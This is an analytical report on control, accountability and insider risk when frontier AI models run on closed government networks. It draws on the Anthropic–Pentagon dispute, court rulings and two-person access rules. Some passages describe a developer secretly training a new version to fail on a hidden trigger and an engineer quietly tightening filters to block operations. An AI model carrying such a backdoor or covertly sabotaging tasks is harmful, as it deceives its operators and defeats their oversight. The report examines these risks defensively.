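Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied punishing them for safety concerns or for speaking out. The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, and Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

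Whichever account is right, an embedded engineer could reasonably conclude that an employer may later treat reporting a concern as mishandling information. The customer also has power over the engineer, since it can decide that the engineer no longer needs access. Altman has told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". That rule is sensible for a supplier, but it may discourage someone who is unsure whether a concern is technical or operational from raising it.

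An engineer who can't tell anyone about misuse may still be able to change a classifier so that the next request of the same kind fails. OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety stack would seem to allow this. The officer would find that requests that used to work now failed, and the engineer might be unable to explain why without admitting that they had judged the operation.

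## Does the customer keep control if the developer's staff run the model?

When the developer's staff run the model, the customer loses much of its day-to-day control. The access that engineers need to stop misuse and repair the model also lets them tighten a filter during an operation the company dislikes, or leave the model broken. Giving those jobs to host staff removes most of that influence. But the developer still trains the next model, and the customer may still depend on another company's employees to keep the current one working.

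### Four powers over a deployed model

A company can interfere with a customer's model in four ways. It can switch the model off, change how the current version behaves, decide what the next version will be like, or withdraw the people who know how to run it.

The customer can always stop its own model, if only by cutting the electricity. The danger is that someone else stops it while the customer needs it. In June 2026, Anthropic pulled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users because of an American government order, as Hale reported in *'Way out of line'* (2026). The dispute lasted weeks before the government lifted its restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Anthropic could do this because it controls access to its commercial service, but it has no connection to a copy on a closed network. To switch that copy off, a developer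 needs an employee at a terminal inside, or a host administrator who agrees to do it.

Changing the model in place means altering its filters, standing instructions, settings or weights after the customer has accepted it. This is harder to notice than a shutdown. Users would see within seconds that a model had stopped answering, but they might work for weeks without realizing that it had become slightly worse at reading maps.

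The developer shapes the next version in nearly every arrangement, because it trains the model in its own data centres before delivery. The exception is an open-weight model, because the customer could hire anyone it liked to train the next version, though it would need many processors and scarce expertise.

The fewer people who can replace a developer's engineers, the more power the developer has from being able to withdraw them. If it recalls the only ten engineers who understand a site's serving system, the model may run normally until the first serious fault, which the remaining staff may be unable to fix.

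| Power | Developer-run | Government-run | Integrator-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | Developer and customer | Customer | Integrator and customer |
| Change its behaviour in place | Developer | Customer | Integrator |
| Shape the next version | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Withdraw the people who run it | Developer | No company, though staff can resign | Integrator |

Under its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI keeps full discretion over the filters, so it can change how the deployed system behaves even if somebody else holds the server passwords. The Pentagon agreed to this on the same day it announced that it was cutting off Anthropic, which had no comparable power over Claude Gov. The Pentagon may believe that its right to use the system for "all lawful purposes" overrides the filters. Even so, the companies' technical control can't explain why the Pentagon kept OpenAI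 and cut off Anthropic.

### The Michael memorandum

Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon, then explained the department's fears in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memorandum contained the government's entire rationale.

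Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or back doors.

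Each of these fears would come true in a different way. Anthropic could interfere during an operation only by switching Claude off or changing it in place. A hidden bias could arrive months before the operation, in a new version that the Pentagon had tested and accepted. The kind of drift Michael described would happen only if the model kept learning after delivery, which Claude Gov doesn't do.

Michael's reasons for expecting sabotage concerned Anthropic's conduct more than its technology. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, when it demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and when it argued its case in the press. He also cited the executive's question about Claude's use in an operation. That operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports that Anthropic submitted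 to the appeals court.

The "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. In a declaration three weeks after the memorandum, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception to a red line. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its two usage limits.

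Even by Michael's account, Anthropic was offering a way to get exceptions to its limits, not adding a new one. An officer with minutes to decide would still hate having to call Anthropic first. How much the call mattered would depend on who ran the model. If the host's staff ran it, an officer who didn't call would have broken a contract, but Claude would still have answered unless its training led it to refuse. If Anthropic's engineers ran it, they could have blocked the request until someone at headquarters approved it.

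### Anthropic's lack of access

Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In California, its main evidence was a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business, about its lack of access. The government never rebutted the declaration and even relied on it to describe how the Pentagon tests new models.

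The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Michael's second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. When the government opposed summary judgment, its lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They said the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly sabotaged.

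In her ruling of 27 August, Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". Because the host ran the model, Anthropic couldn't switch it off or change it in place. The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could do either, and argued only about the next version.

Lin didn't think that argument was enough either. The law before her, section 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law against hacks and other covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She noted that many defence software suppliers could hide something in an update, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon said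 it didn't trust the company.

She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The appeals court that heard the parallel case rejected both claims.

Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, and Anthropic was willing to help remove its products through the ordinary purchasing rules. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had still underestimated the problem, because a military that relies on a model can't plan properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses of it. That is a sensible worry about a supplier's terms, but it is weaker as evidence of sabotage, because a supplier planning sabotage would have little reason to announce its objections first.

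### The appeals court and the next version

Hegseth had also labelled Anthropic a risk under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across federal purchasing. The law firm Jones Walker explains that a challenge under this law goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Two courts therefore considered nearly the same events.

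The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found a risk without relying on a kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, they reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it would eventually have to accept another model from Anthropic, with whatever behaviour the company had trained into it.

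The wording of the 2018 law helped the government. The law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain lawful requests fits both definitions. The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

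The two courts disagree less about the facts than their rulings suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Neither court found that Anthropic could interfere with a running model.

The majority was right that a customer still depends on the developer when the host's staff run the model. However, its reading of the law would apply to almost any frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is equally true of the models the Pentagon bought instead. Anthropic stood out because it refused to accept a contract term. The majority acknowledged this when it wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", in a passage that Reason's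 *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so refers only to deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, the law was never meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026).

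*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, says Henderson argued that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This appears to be a mistake, because CCIA quotes her arguing the opposite, and Reason reports that she thought the law didn't authorise the Pentagon's action.

Henderson's distinction between open and hidden restrictions is useful to any customer. If a developer announces what its next model will refuse, the customer can test for those refusals and buy a different model for that work. The customer cannot prepare this way for secret sabotage. The majority's definition puts both kinds of supplier in the same category, though the customer would need very different precautions against them.

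On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

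The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's evidence, that the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, is suggestive but limited. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

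### How a new version reaches the customer

Shaping the next version gives Anthropic slower and less precise control than its other powers over the model itself. Anthropic can only replace Claude Gov as a whole, and the cloud providers or the Pentagon can reject the new model and keep the old one running if they dislike what they find in testing. To obstruct a particular raid this way, Anthropic would have to guess months ahead what sort of request the planners would make, train the model to fail at it, and get that model past the testers.

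Lin noted that the government's record didn't discuss why this testing would miss drift or hidden biases. There is a fairly good argument that testing could miss them. Suppose the testers try 10,000 prompts, and the new model fails badly on 1 request in 100,000. The tests would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault (0.99999^10,000). A command that sends 50,000 requests a day would run into it about once every two days.

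With a million test prompts, the chance of missing such a fault falls below 0.01%. But that figure holds only for faults that occur at random. A saboteur could train the model to fail when a prompt contains something testers are unlikely to include, such as the name of a particular port. The Pentagon's best defence is probably to test with real requests from past operations, which a developer would find hard to predict.

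Host staff can't prevent this kind of sabotage, because the fault is already in the weights when the host receives them, but they can respond to it more easily. If the new model behaves strangely, host administrators can go back to the previous one without asking the developer, as long as they kept a copy. In a developer-run deployment, the people deciding whether to go back would work for the company that caused the problem.

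The customer also needs to know that the model now answering requests is the one it tested. A standard check is to compare cryptographic fingerprints of the tested files and the installed files. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If the developer's engineers install the model, someone on the customer's side should run this check. This gives the customer some independence, but the person running the check needs to read the weights, so one more person could copy them.

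Operators can also influence later versions indirectly. A developer whose engineers watched the system every day would learn much more about how officers use it than Anthropic could from the Pentagon's feedback. The developer could use that knowledge to make the next model more helpful or to train more precise refusals.

A customer can refuse new versions indefinitely, but the disadvantage of doing so grows with time. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and approval takes two, so the customer's current model is between two and six months old. If the relationship breaks down, the customer loses nothing on the first day, but a year later its newest model is between 14 and 18 months old, and an adversary may be using something much better. The developer's hold over the customer therefore depends largely on whether another supplier can deliver a comparable model in the meantime.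 The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies make that more likely, although each replacement would still have to be tested.

### Leaving a supplier

The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude shows that a customer can depend on a supplier that has no access to the customer's machines. The removal order, which also applied to defence contractors, set a 180-day deadline. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the order to 5 March, so the deadline would have fallen on 1 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

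Several civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within about a week. Homeland Security's leaders told staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. The agencies may not have replaced what they lost, but they evidently thought they could manage without it.

The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted Anthropic to keep serving it for up to six months. Hegseth announced this in the same post in which he ordered the supply chain label. President Trump told the company to be helpful during the transition or face "major civil and criminal consequences". It is odd to demand continued service from a supplier you consider a potential saboteur, and Anthropic pointed to this contradiction in its emergency motion to the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's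 summary.

The Pentagon probably needed six months to find every product with Claude inside it, choose a substitute for each, and test the result. It can't have needed that long just to replace administrators, because host staff were already running Claude. Contractors had built Claude into their own products to varying degrees, and some had used it to write software. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining how each prime contractor used Claude, which suggests that the Pentagon had no complete list.

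If Anthropic's engineers had been running the servers, the Pentagon would have had to replace them as well as the model. The average wait for a first Top Secret clearance is 243 days, about two months longer than the order allowed. Replacements who already held clearances would still have had to learn the system from the engineers they were replacing.

Anthropic didn't try to exploit the Pentagon's dependence, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Another company might be less cooperative or go bankrupt. A contract can require the developer to keep helping for a period after termination. This matters most when the developer's staff run the model, because the customer would otherwise be left with machines that nobody on its own staff knows how to run.

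The government also has ways to compel a supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. In a host-run deployment, such an order could keep the existing model in use, since the customer already has the model file and people who can run it. The order would probably work less well if the customer depended on the developer's engineers, because they could resign, and those who stayed under protest might not work hard on repairs.

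Having the host's staff run the model doesn't guarantee that the customer controls its own system, because the host may be another company. The Army had this problem with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a battlefield system that the defence company Anduril was building with partners including Palantir. An internal Army memorandum from September 2025, which Reuters reported on that October, rated an early version "very high risk". It warned that the Army couldn't control which users saw which data, see what they were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Army officials said they had since dealt with the weaknesses, and Anduril called the memorandum an outdated snapshot.

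NGC2 was a command system, not a frontier model, and the memorandum described a prototype. But a customer could easily end up in the same position with an integrator that runs a model for it. Although the developer would have no access, the integrator could switch the model off, change its behaviour or withdraw its staff in a dispute of its own. To guard against that, the customer would need employees who can read the logs, inspect the software and take over the administrator accounts, and who regularly practise running the system without the integrator.

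## Who answers for a leak or a failure?

If someone steals the weights from a government site, the developer suffers most of the commercial loss, whoever employed the thief. The thief's employer has more effect on who investigates, who can punish the thief and whether the developer finds out. A developer that runs the model itself will almost certainly learn of a theft by its own engineer, but will have nobody to recover its losses from. If the host runs the model, the developer may have someone to sue but might never hear of the theft.

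### The same theft under three employers

In a hypothetical case, an administrator on the night shift at a secret military site copies two terabytes of weights to a portable drive, takes the drive home and later sells it to a foreign buyer. At 500 megabytes a second, the copying takes about 67 minutes.

The serving software reads all the weights whenever it restarts, so a log entry showing that someone read them at 2 a.m. might not look odd. Connecting a portable drive should attract attention, if the site logs such connections and somebody checks the log. The host's security staff are the most likely to check it.

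| | Developer-run | Government-run | Integrator-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to notice | The host's security staff or the developer | The agency's security staff | The agency's or the integrator's security staff |
| Who must hear of it | The government's security officials, and the FBI if spying is possible | The agency's security officials and the FBI | The government's security officials, and the FBI if spying is possible |
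| Who investigates | The government, with the developer's help | The government | The government, with the integrator's help |
| Who can dismiss the administrator | The developer | The agency | The integrator |
| Whom the developer could sue | The administrator | The administrator; perhaps the government | The administrator; perhaps the integrator |
| Whether the developer learns of it | Almost certainly | If the agency chooses to tell it or has agreed to | If the integrator or the government chooses to tell it or has agreed to |

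A drive connected to a secret network normally counts as secret too. Stealing a drive that holds model weights therefore breaches the government's security rules, even if the weights are only a company's trade secret. The law is unsettled on whether the government could classify the weights themselves.

### If the thief works for the developer

The American industrial security rules (32 CFR Part 117) require any company with a facility clearance to have an insider-threat programme under a named senior official. The company must report worrying information about its cleared employees and any loss of classified material, and it must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage. A developer therefore can't lawfully fire the administrator without reporting what happened.

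The developer would still have reasons to delay reporting a leak. It could lose its facility clearance or its contract, and the first evidence may be ambiguous. The customer would also worry about its users' prompts, and would want its own investigators to examine the machines, not just read the developer's account.

The developer could sue the administrator for stealing trade secrets, but few engineers could repay even the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. If the drive also held prompts, the government might try to recover its own costs from the developer. The developer would then pay for both losses, although it would at least have been able to choose and supervise the person who caused them.

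### If the thief works for the government

The developer can't discipline or dismiss a civil servant who administers the model. The agency can cut off that person's access at once, though dismissal may take longer under public employment rules. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, punishable by up to a year in prison and removal from office. But the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the Act, so the developer would have to rely on prosecutors, who could also use the tougher laws against economic espionage.

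Suing the government is harder than suing a company because the government has consented only to certain kinds of claim, and none of them fits this theft well. Under *27.201-1 General*, part of the main rulebook for federal purchasing, a company whose copyright the government infringes can only sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, not for an order to stop the copying. The rule covers infringement "by or on behalf of the Government", and an administrator who sells weights to a foreign buyer isn't acting on the government's behalf. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training process produces them, not a person. No American court seems to have ruled on this.

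The copyright route is better suited to cases where a customer makes more copies than it paid for, as happened to the software company 4DD Holdings. The Pentagon wanted to share health records with the Department of Veterans Affairs and asked its lead contractor, Systems Made Simple, to choose the software, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* (2026). The contractor picked 4DD's program, TETRA, and the government bought a limited number of licences through a reseller. The contractor then made thousands of unauthorised copies while developing and testing the system, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's case summary, *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* (2026).

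4DD found the extra copies and at first accepted payment for them at the agreed licence rate. It later sued for infringement, and the court penalised the government for destroying evidence. 4DD won about $12.7 million, which would be significant for a small software company but is only about a sixth of GPT-4's reported training cost.

In July 2026 the appeals court vacated even that award and sent the case back. The law entitles the copyright owner to "reasonable and entire compensation", as the law firm Wiley explains in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026). The trial court had worked out what the two sides would have agreed if they had negotiated over the extra copies. The appeals court accepted that method but said the trial court should have ignored later events that the parties couldn't have foreseen, such as the end of the government's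 use of TETRA, and shouldn't have added damages that didn't compensate for a loss. 4DD has asked the full court to reconsider, as Lyskawa reported in *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (2026).

An imaginary negotiation would be an awkward way to value frontier weights. A developer might sell an agency a second installation for a known price, but it would probably refuse to sell an unrestricted copy at any price the agency would pay. The developer would also have to find out about the copying, as 4DD did, and without access to a closed network it would need someone inside to tell it.

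A trade secrets claim is another possibility. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows lawsuits over wrongs that federal employees commit within the scope of their jobs. In *U.S. Marine, Inc. v. United States* (2013), the Navy had given contractors detailed drawings of a special operations boat, labeled to restrict their use, without the builder's consent. U.S. Marine sued under the Act and won damages, but nine years after the Navy shared the drawings, an appeals court held that the company had sued in the wrong court.

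The Navy had shared those drawings as part of its official work, but in the hypothetical theft, government lawyers would argue that selling weights was not part of the administrator's job, so the Act didn't apply. The developer might reply that the agency had supervised the administrator carelessly. If the developer had a direct contract in which the agency promised to protect the weights, it could also claim that the agency broke that promise, which looks like its best option. The outcome will remain uncertain until someone brings a case like this.

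### If the thief works for an integrator

An integrator with a facility clearance has the same duties as a developer to report to the government, but Part 117 doesn't require it to tell the company whose trade secrets it lost. The developer would need to require prompt notice in its own contract with the integrator. Otherwise, the integrator could report the theft to the Pentagon and dismiss the administrator without telling the developer.

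The developer may have a stronger claim for money against an integrator than against an agency, because a private company has no general immunity. If a contractor infringes a copyright with the government's authorisation, the owner must sue the government instead. But this protection doesn't cover a contractor's own unauthorised choices, according to another article by Wiley, *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*. An integrator that copied the weights to a second site on the Pentagon's orders might be protected, though it could hardly say that the Pentagon had authorised the theft. It could say that the administrator acted alone, and the developer would then have to show that the integrator had broken its contract or been careless.

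A Pentagon purchasing clause might help a developer that has no contract with the company running its model. *252.227-7025 Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2025) covers technical data and software that the government gives a contractor with a restrictive legend, a label limiting their use. The contractor agrees that the owner named on the label has a "right of direct action" against it for unauthorised copying or disclosure. The contractor must also bind its employees to secrecy before they see the material, and cover the government's costs if it misuses the material.

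The clause applies only to material that the government supplies. It was not written with model weights in mind and never mentions them, but it could apply if the Pentagon received Claude's weights and handed them to an integrator. It presumably wouldn't apply if Anthropic delivered the weights straight to the integrator.

Most frontier models are commercial products, and the clause's section on commercial material covers "technical data" but not software. Lawyers could argue that weights are data because they are a file of numbers, or software because a computer uses them to produce output. A different section covers software built specially for the government. That section might apply to a model such as Claude Gov, although a modified commercial product may still count as commercial. No court appears to have decided how the clause applies to weights. A developer could avoid some of the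 uncertainty by negotiating a special licence, which the clause also recognises, and labelling every drive accordingly.

The clause sets stricter rules for "covered Government support contractors", which advise the government on managing a programme. They must notify the owner within 30 days of using its material and sign a nondisclosure agreement with the owner on request. In a rulemaking notice reproduced by Justia (2013), the Pentagon confirmed that the owner has the right to sue these contractors. But an integrator that runs a model every day isn't giving independent advice, so these rules probably don't apply to it. The 30-day notice concerns ordinary access, so it wouldn't necessarily alert the developer to a theft.

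A developer that supplies its model through another company may also be unable to bring a contract claim against the government. Wiley describes such a ruling, which involved a reseller, in "Board of Contract Appeals Holds That Software Licensor Who Delivered Software Through...", and suggests that the vendor may be able to get the prime contractor to sponsor its claim. In the hypothetical theft, however, the prime contractor could be the thief's employer, and it would be reluctant to sponsor a claim that drew attention to its own supervision.

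The same problems could arise in a building that appears to be run entirely by the government. At Los Alamos, the administrators probably work for Triad, a contractor. The Trade Secrets Act is aimed mainly at federal employees, so it might not cover someone there who took OpenAI's weights. OpenAI would have to check its own contract and Triad's to find out whom it could hold responsible.

### The question that Palantir passed on

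An integrator also passes information between the developer and the customer, and can change its meaning. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that soon after the Maduro raid in January 2026, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. According to a senior defence official, the executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved of how the military had used Claude, and told the Pentagon so.

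An administration official gave a slightly different version in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, saying that an Anthropic executive had contacted Palantir to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official said the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot.

Anthropic called the account that Albergotti reported "false" and said it hadn't discussed the matter with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The raid could therefore have come up in a technical conversation. An engineer's question about how well Claude had performed could easily sound like a moral objection to someone already nervous about Anthropic's usage limits. The Anthropic official may also have disapproved. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, declined to describe the discussions in an interview with Mathews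 (2026), *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, so the public has no first-hand account from Palantir.

The report still had a large effect. Emil Michael recalled wondering whether a guardrail or refusal might stop the software during the next such raid and put troops at risk (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’ when defense leaders realized how*). He took the matter to Hegseth, and described a "whoa moment" as the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they relied on one supplier. Lawsuits followed within weeks, though the dispute over contract terms had begun before the raid.

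If Anthropic's engineers had been running Claude at the site, one of them might have asked an officer the question, and the officer could have asked what the engineer meant. But the Pentagon might have been even more alarmed, because an engineer with administrator access could have acted on their doubts. Secrecy rules might also have kept the engineer from telling headquarters anything.

Palantir had a commercial reason to tell the Pentagon about Anthropic's apparent doubts, because it sold to the Pentagon and its products depended on Claude. It would have had much less reason to tell Anthropic about a possible breach of the usage policy. Albergotti notes that Palantir, on principle, doesn't try to control how the government uses its technology. A developer that relies on an integrator for news should expect to hear late, if at all, about anything that embarrasses the integrator or the customer.

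### Wrong answers and outages

Most failures will be more ordinary than a theft. Suppose an officer asks whether a bridge can carry a 60-tonne vehicle, and the system wrongly answers yes. Karp told Mathews, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs", so an officer using Claude through Palantir's software would have good reason to complain to Palantir first. Palantir might blame Claude, but people at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up only about 10% to 20% of a customised application, so the fault could be in many other parts of it.

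| Possible cause | Who is responsible if an integrator runs the model | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned something false in training | The developer | Ask an unmodified copy of the model the same question |
| Operators stored the weights less precisely to save memory | The integrator | Compare answers from the original weights |
| The application supplied an out-of-date survey of the bridge | The integrator or the customer | Read everything the application sent to the model |
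| Someone changed the model's standing instructions | The integrator | Read the record of changes |
| The officer left out an important detail | The customer | Read the officer's question |

Nearly all these checks need the full prompt, which is probably secret. The developer therefore can't take the prompt back to headquarters and test it on a clean copy of the model, which it would need to do to defend itself properly. The host could write an unclassified version, but changing the wording may also make the error disappear. If the developer's cleared engineers ran the model, they could test the prompt on site. But they would be investigating their own employer's product, so the host would want to see the test results as well as the conclusion.

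Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show how a technical problem can turn into an accusation. Government lawyers raised the episode repeatedly in the later lawsuit, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the agency considered the model's limits malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the solution. Any fault could lie as much with whoever chose the commercial version of Claude for disease research as with the company that trained it.

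It can be hard to hold anyone responsible for outages, because they can add up even when every company meets its target. Suppose a service depends on a cloud company, an integrator's application, the model's serving software and the customer's own network, and each just meets a target of 99.5% uptime. Each is down for about 44 hours a year. If the failures are independent, all four work at the same time only 98.0% of the time (0.995^4), so the customer loses about 174 hours a year, which is more than a week.

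The customer can make one company answer for the whole service. An integrator acting as prime contractor is an obvious choice, because it already deals with the other suppliers. But it can't repair the weights, so it would need a matching promise from the developer. A developer that ran the model could answer for both the weights and the serving software, but it would still depend on the cloud company and the customer's network.

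The Pentagon can also punish poor work when it awards later contracts. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that officials rate a contractor's performance at least once a year, and that other officials consult the ratings before choosing suppliers. The ratings are exempt from release under freedom of information law, so outsiders can't use them to learn which company caused a failure. A developer that works under an integrator may not get its own rating, since the system is designed mainly for prime contractors. Its reputation would then depend on what the integrator told the customer.

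### What Congress has asked for

Congress has told the Pentagon to write security rules for AI contractors but hasn't itself set a personnel standard for them. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Secretary to develop a framework for the physical and digital security of AI systems. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, expressly includes model weights, covers theft, tampering and insider threats, and calls for the strictest protection for the most capable systems.

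The framework must address insider risk "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which plainly includes a government administrator but doesn't plainly include an engineer at OpenAI or Palantir. A separate part of the section orders the Pentagon to make companies follow the framework's best practices if they develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. Both a developer and an integrator would fit that description. The Pentagon could therefore require the same screening and access limits from each, though Congress left that decision to the Pentagon.

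The section also directs the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and to fit the rules to each company's task. An integrator that stores the weights might face stricter staffing rules than a developer that only supplies them. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the framework is meant to apply to contractors through the Pentagon's purchasing rules and its existing programme for certifying their cybersecurity. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, a market analyst's forecast, predicts that the act's cloud provisions together will affect workforce screening in particular, but section 1513 itself contains no screening rule.

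The Pentagon owed Congress a progress update on section 1513 by mid-June 2026. Section 1512 required a wider review of how the department secures its AI, with findings due by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The review was to identify gaps and recommend any further powers the department needs. Those could have included authority over contractors' staff, but a recommendation to Congress doesn't bind an integrator. Neither provision, as enacted, requires a host to tell the developer when someone steals the model's weights.

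## Can staff from both sides share the work and check each other?

Staff from both sides can check each other, but only if each side understands what the other is doing. Requiring one person from each employer for every sensitive action would stop a theft by either team acting alone. It would also let either employer halt the work by withholding its staff, which a military customer may refuse to accept. Pairing an expert with an observer who can't follow the work adds much less security, as Microsoft's support for Pentagon cloud systems showed.

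### Dividing the system between two teams

The simplest mixed arrangement divides the system into layers, with the host's staff running the machines, storage and network and the developer's engineers running the serving software and filters. Each team does the work it knows best, and the host keeps control of its own network. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, with its cloud hosting and embedded engineers, may work roughly this way.

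Sharing the work protects the host from the developer's engineers fairly well. An engineer who runs the serving software can read the weights, but must get them past controls that the host's staff maintain. If the host blocked the drive ports and limited traffic leaving the serving machines to 10 megabits a second, the machines could still send text answers, but moving two terabytes of weights to another computer would take about 18 days. The limit would do little to protect prompts, which are much smaller.

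The developer gets less protection against the host, whose machine administrators could still copy the weights or send requests straight to the model, bypassing the filters. The developer might notice if the model had answered 50,000 requests in a day and the filters had scored only 48,000. But the host's administrators control the machines that produce both counts and could falsify them.

Dividing the work this way also gives both teams access to the weights, which in the earlier staffing example meant 16 people instead of 10. Some faults will be hard for either team to diagnose alone, because each sees only its own readings. Slow answers, for example, could come from a crowded network or a bad setting in the serving software. During an urgent repair, someone will be tempted to lend a password to the other team, which may permanently weaken the separation between them.

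### One person from each employer

A stricter design requires one person from each employer to approve any action that could expose or alter the weights. Suppose a site has five developer engineers and five host administrators. If any two of them can approve an action, there are 45 pairs who could steal the weights together, as in the earlier staffing example. If the two must have different employers, there are 25. Under that example's assumptions, and if each person decides independently whether to steal, the annual risk of theft falls from about 45 in a million to 25 in a million. This gain is modest, and the rule makes every shift harder to staff.

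The gain from pairing staff from both sides is larger if colleagues tend to go wrong together, or if their employer gives an improper order. The table assumes that both people pay attention and that no account works without a partner.

| Attempt | Any two people can approve | One person from each employer must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer tries to copy the weights at night | Fails | Fails |
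| Two colleagues on the same team agree to sell a copy | Succeeds | Fails |
| The developer tells its engineers to alter the model secretly | Succeeds | Fails if the host's person understands the change |
| The agency tells its administrators to make an unlicensed copy | Succeeds | Fails |
| A foreign service recruits one person on each team | Succeeds | Succeeds |

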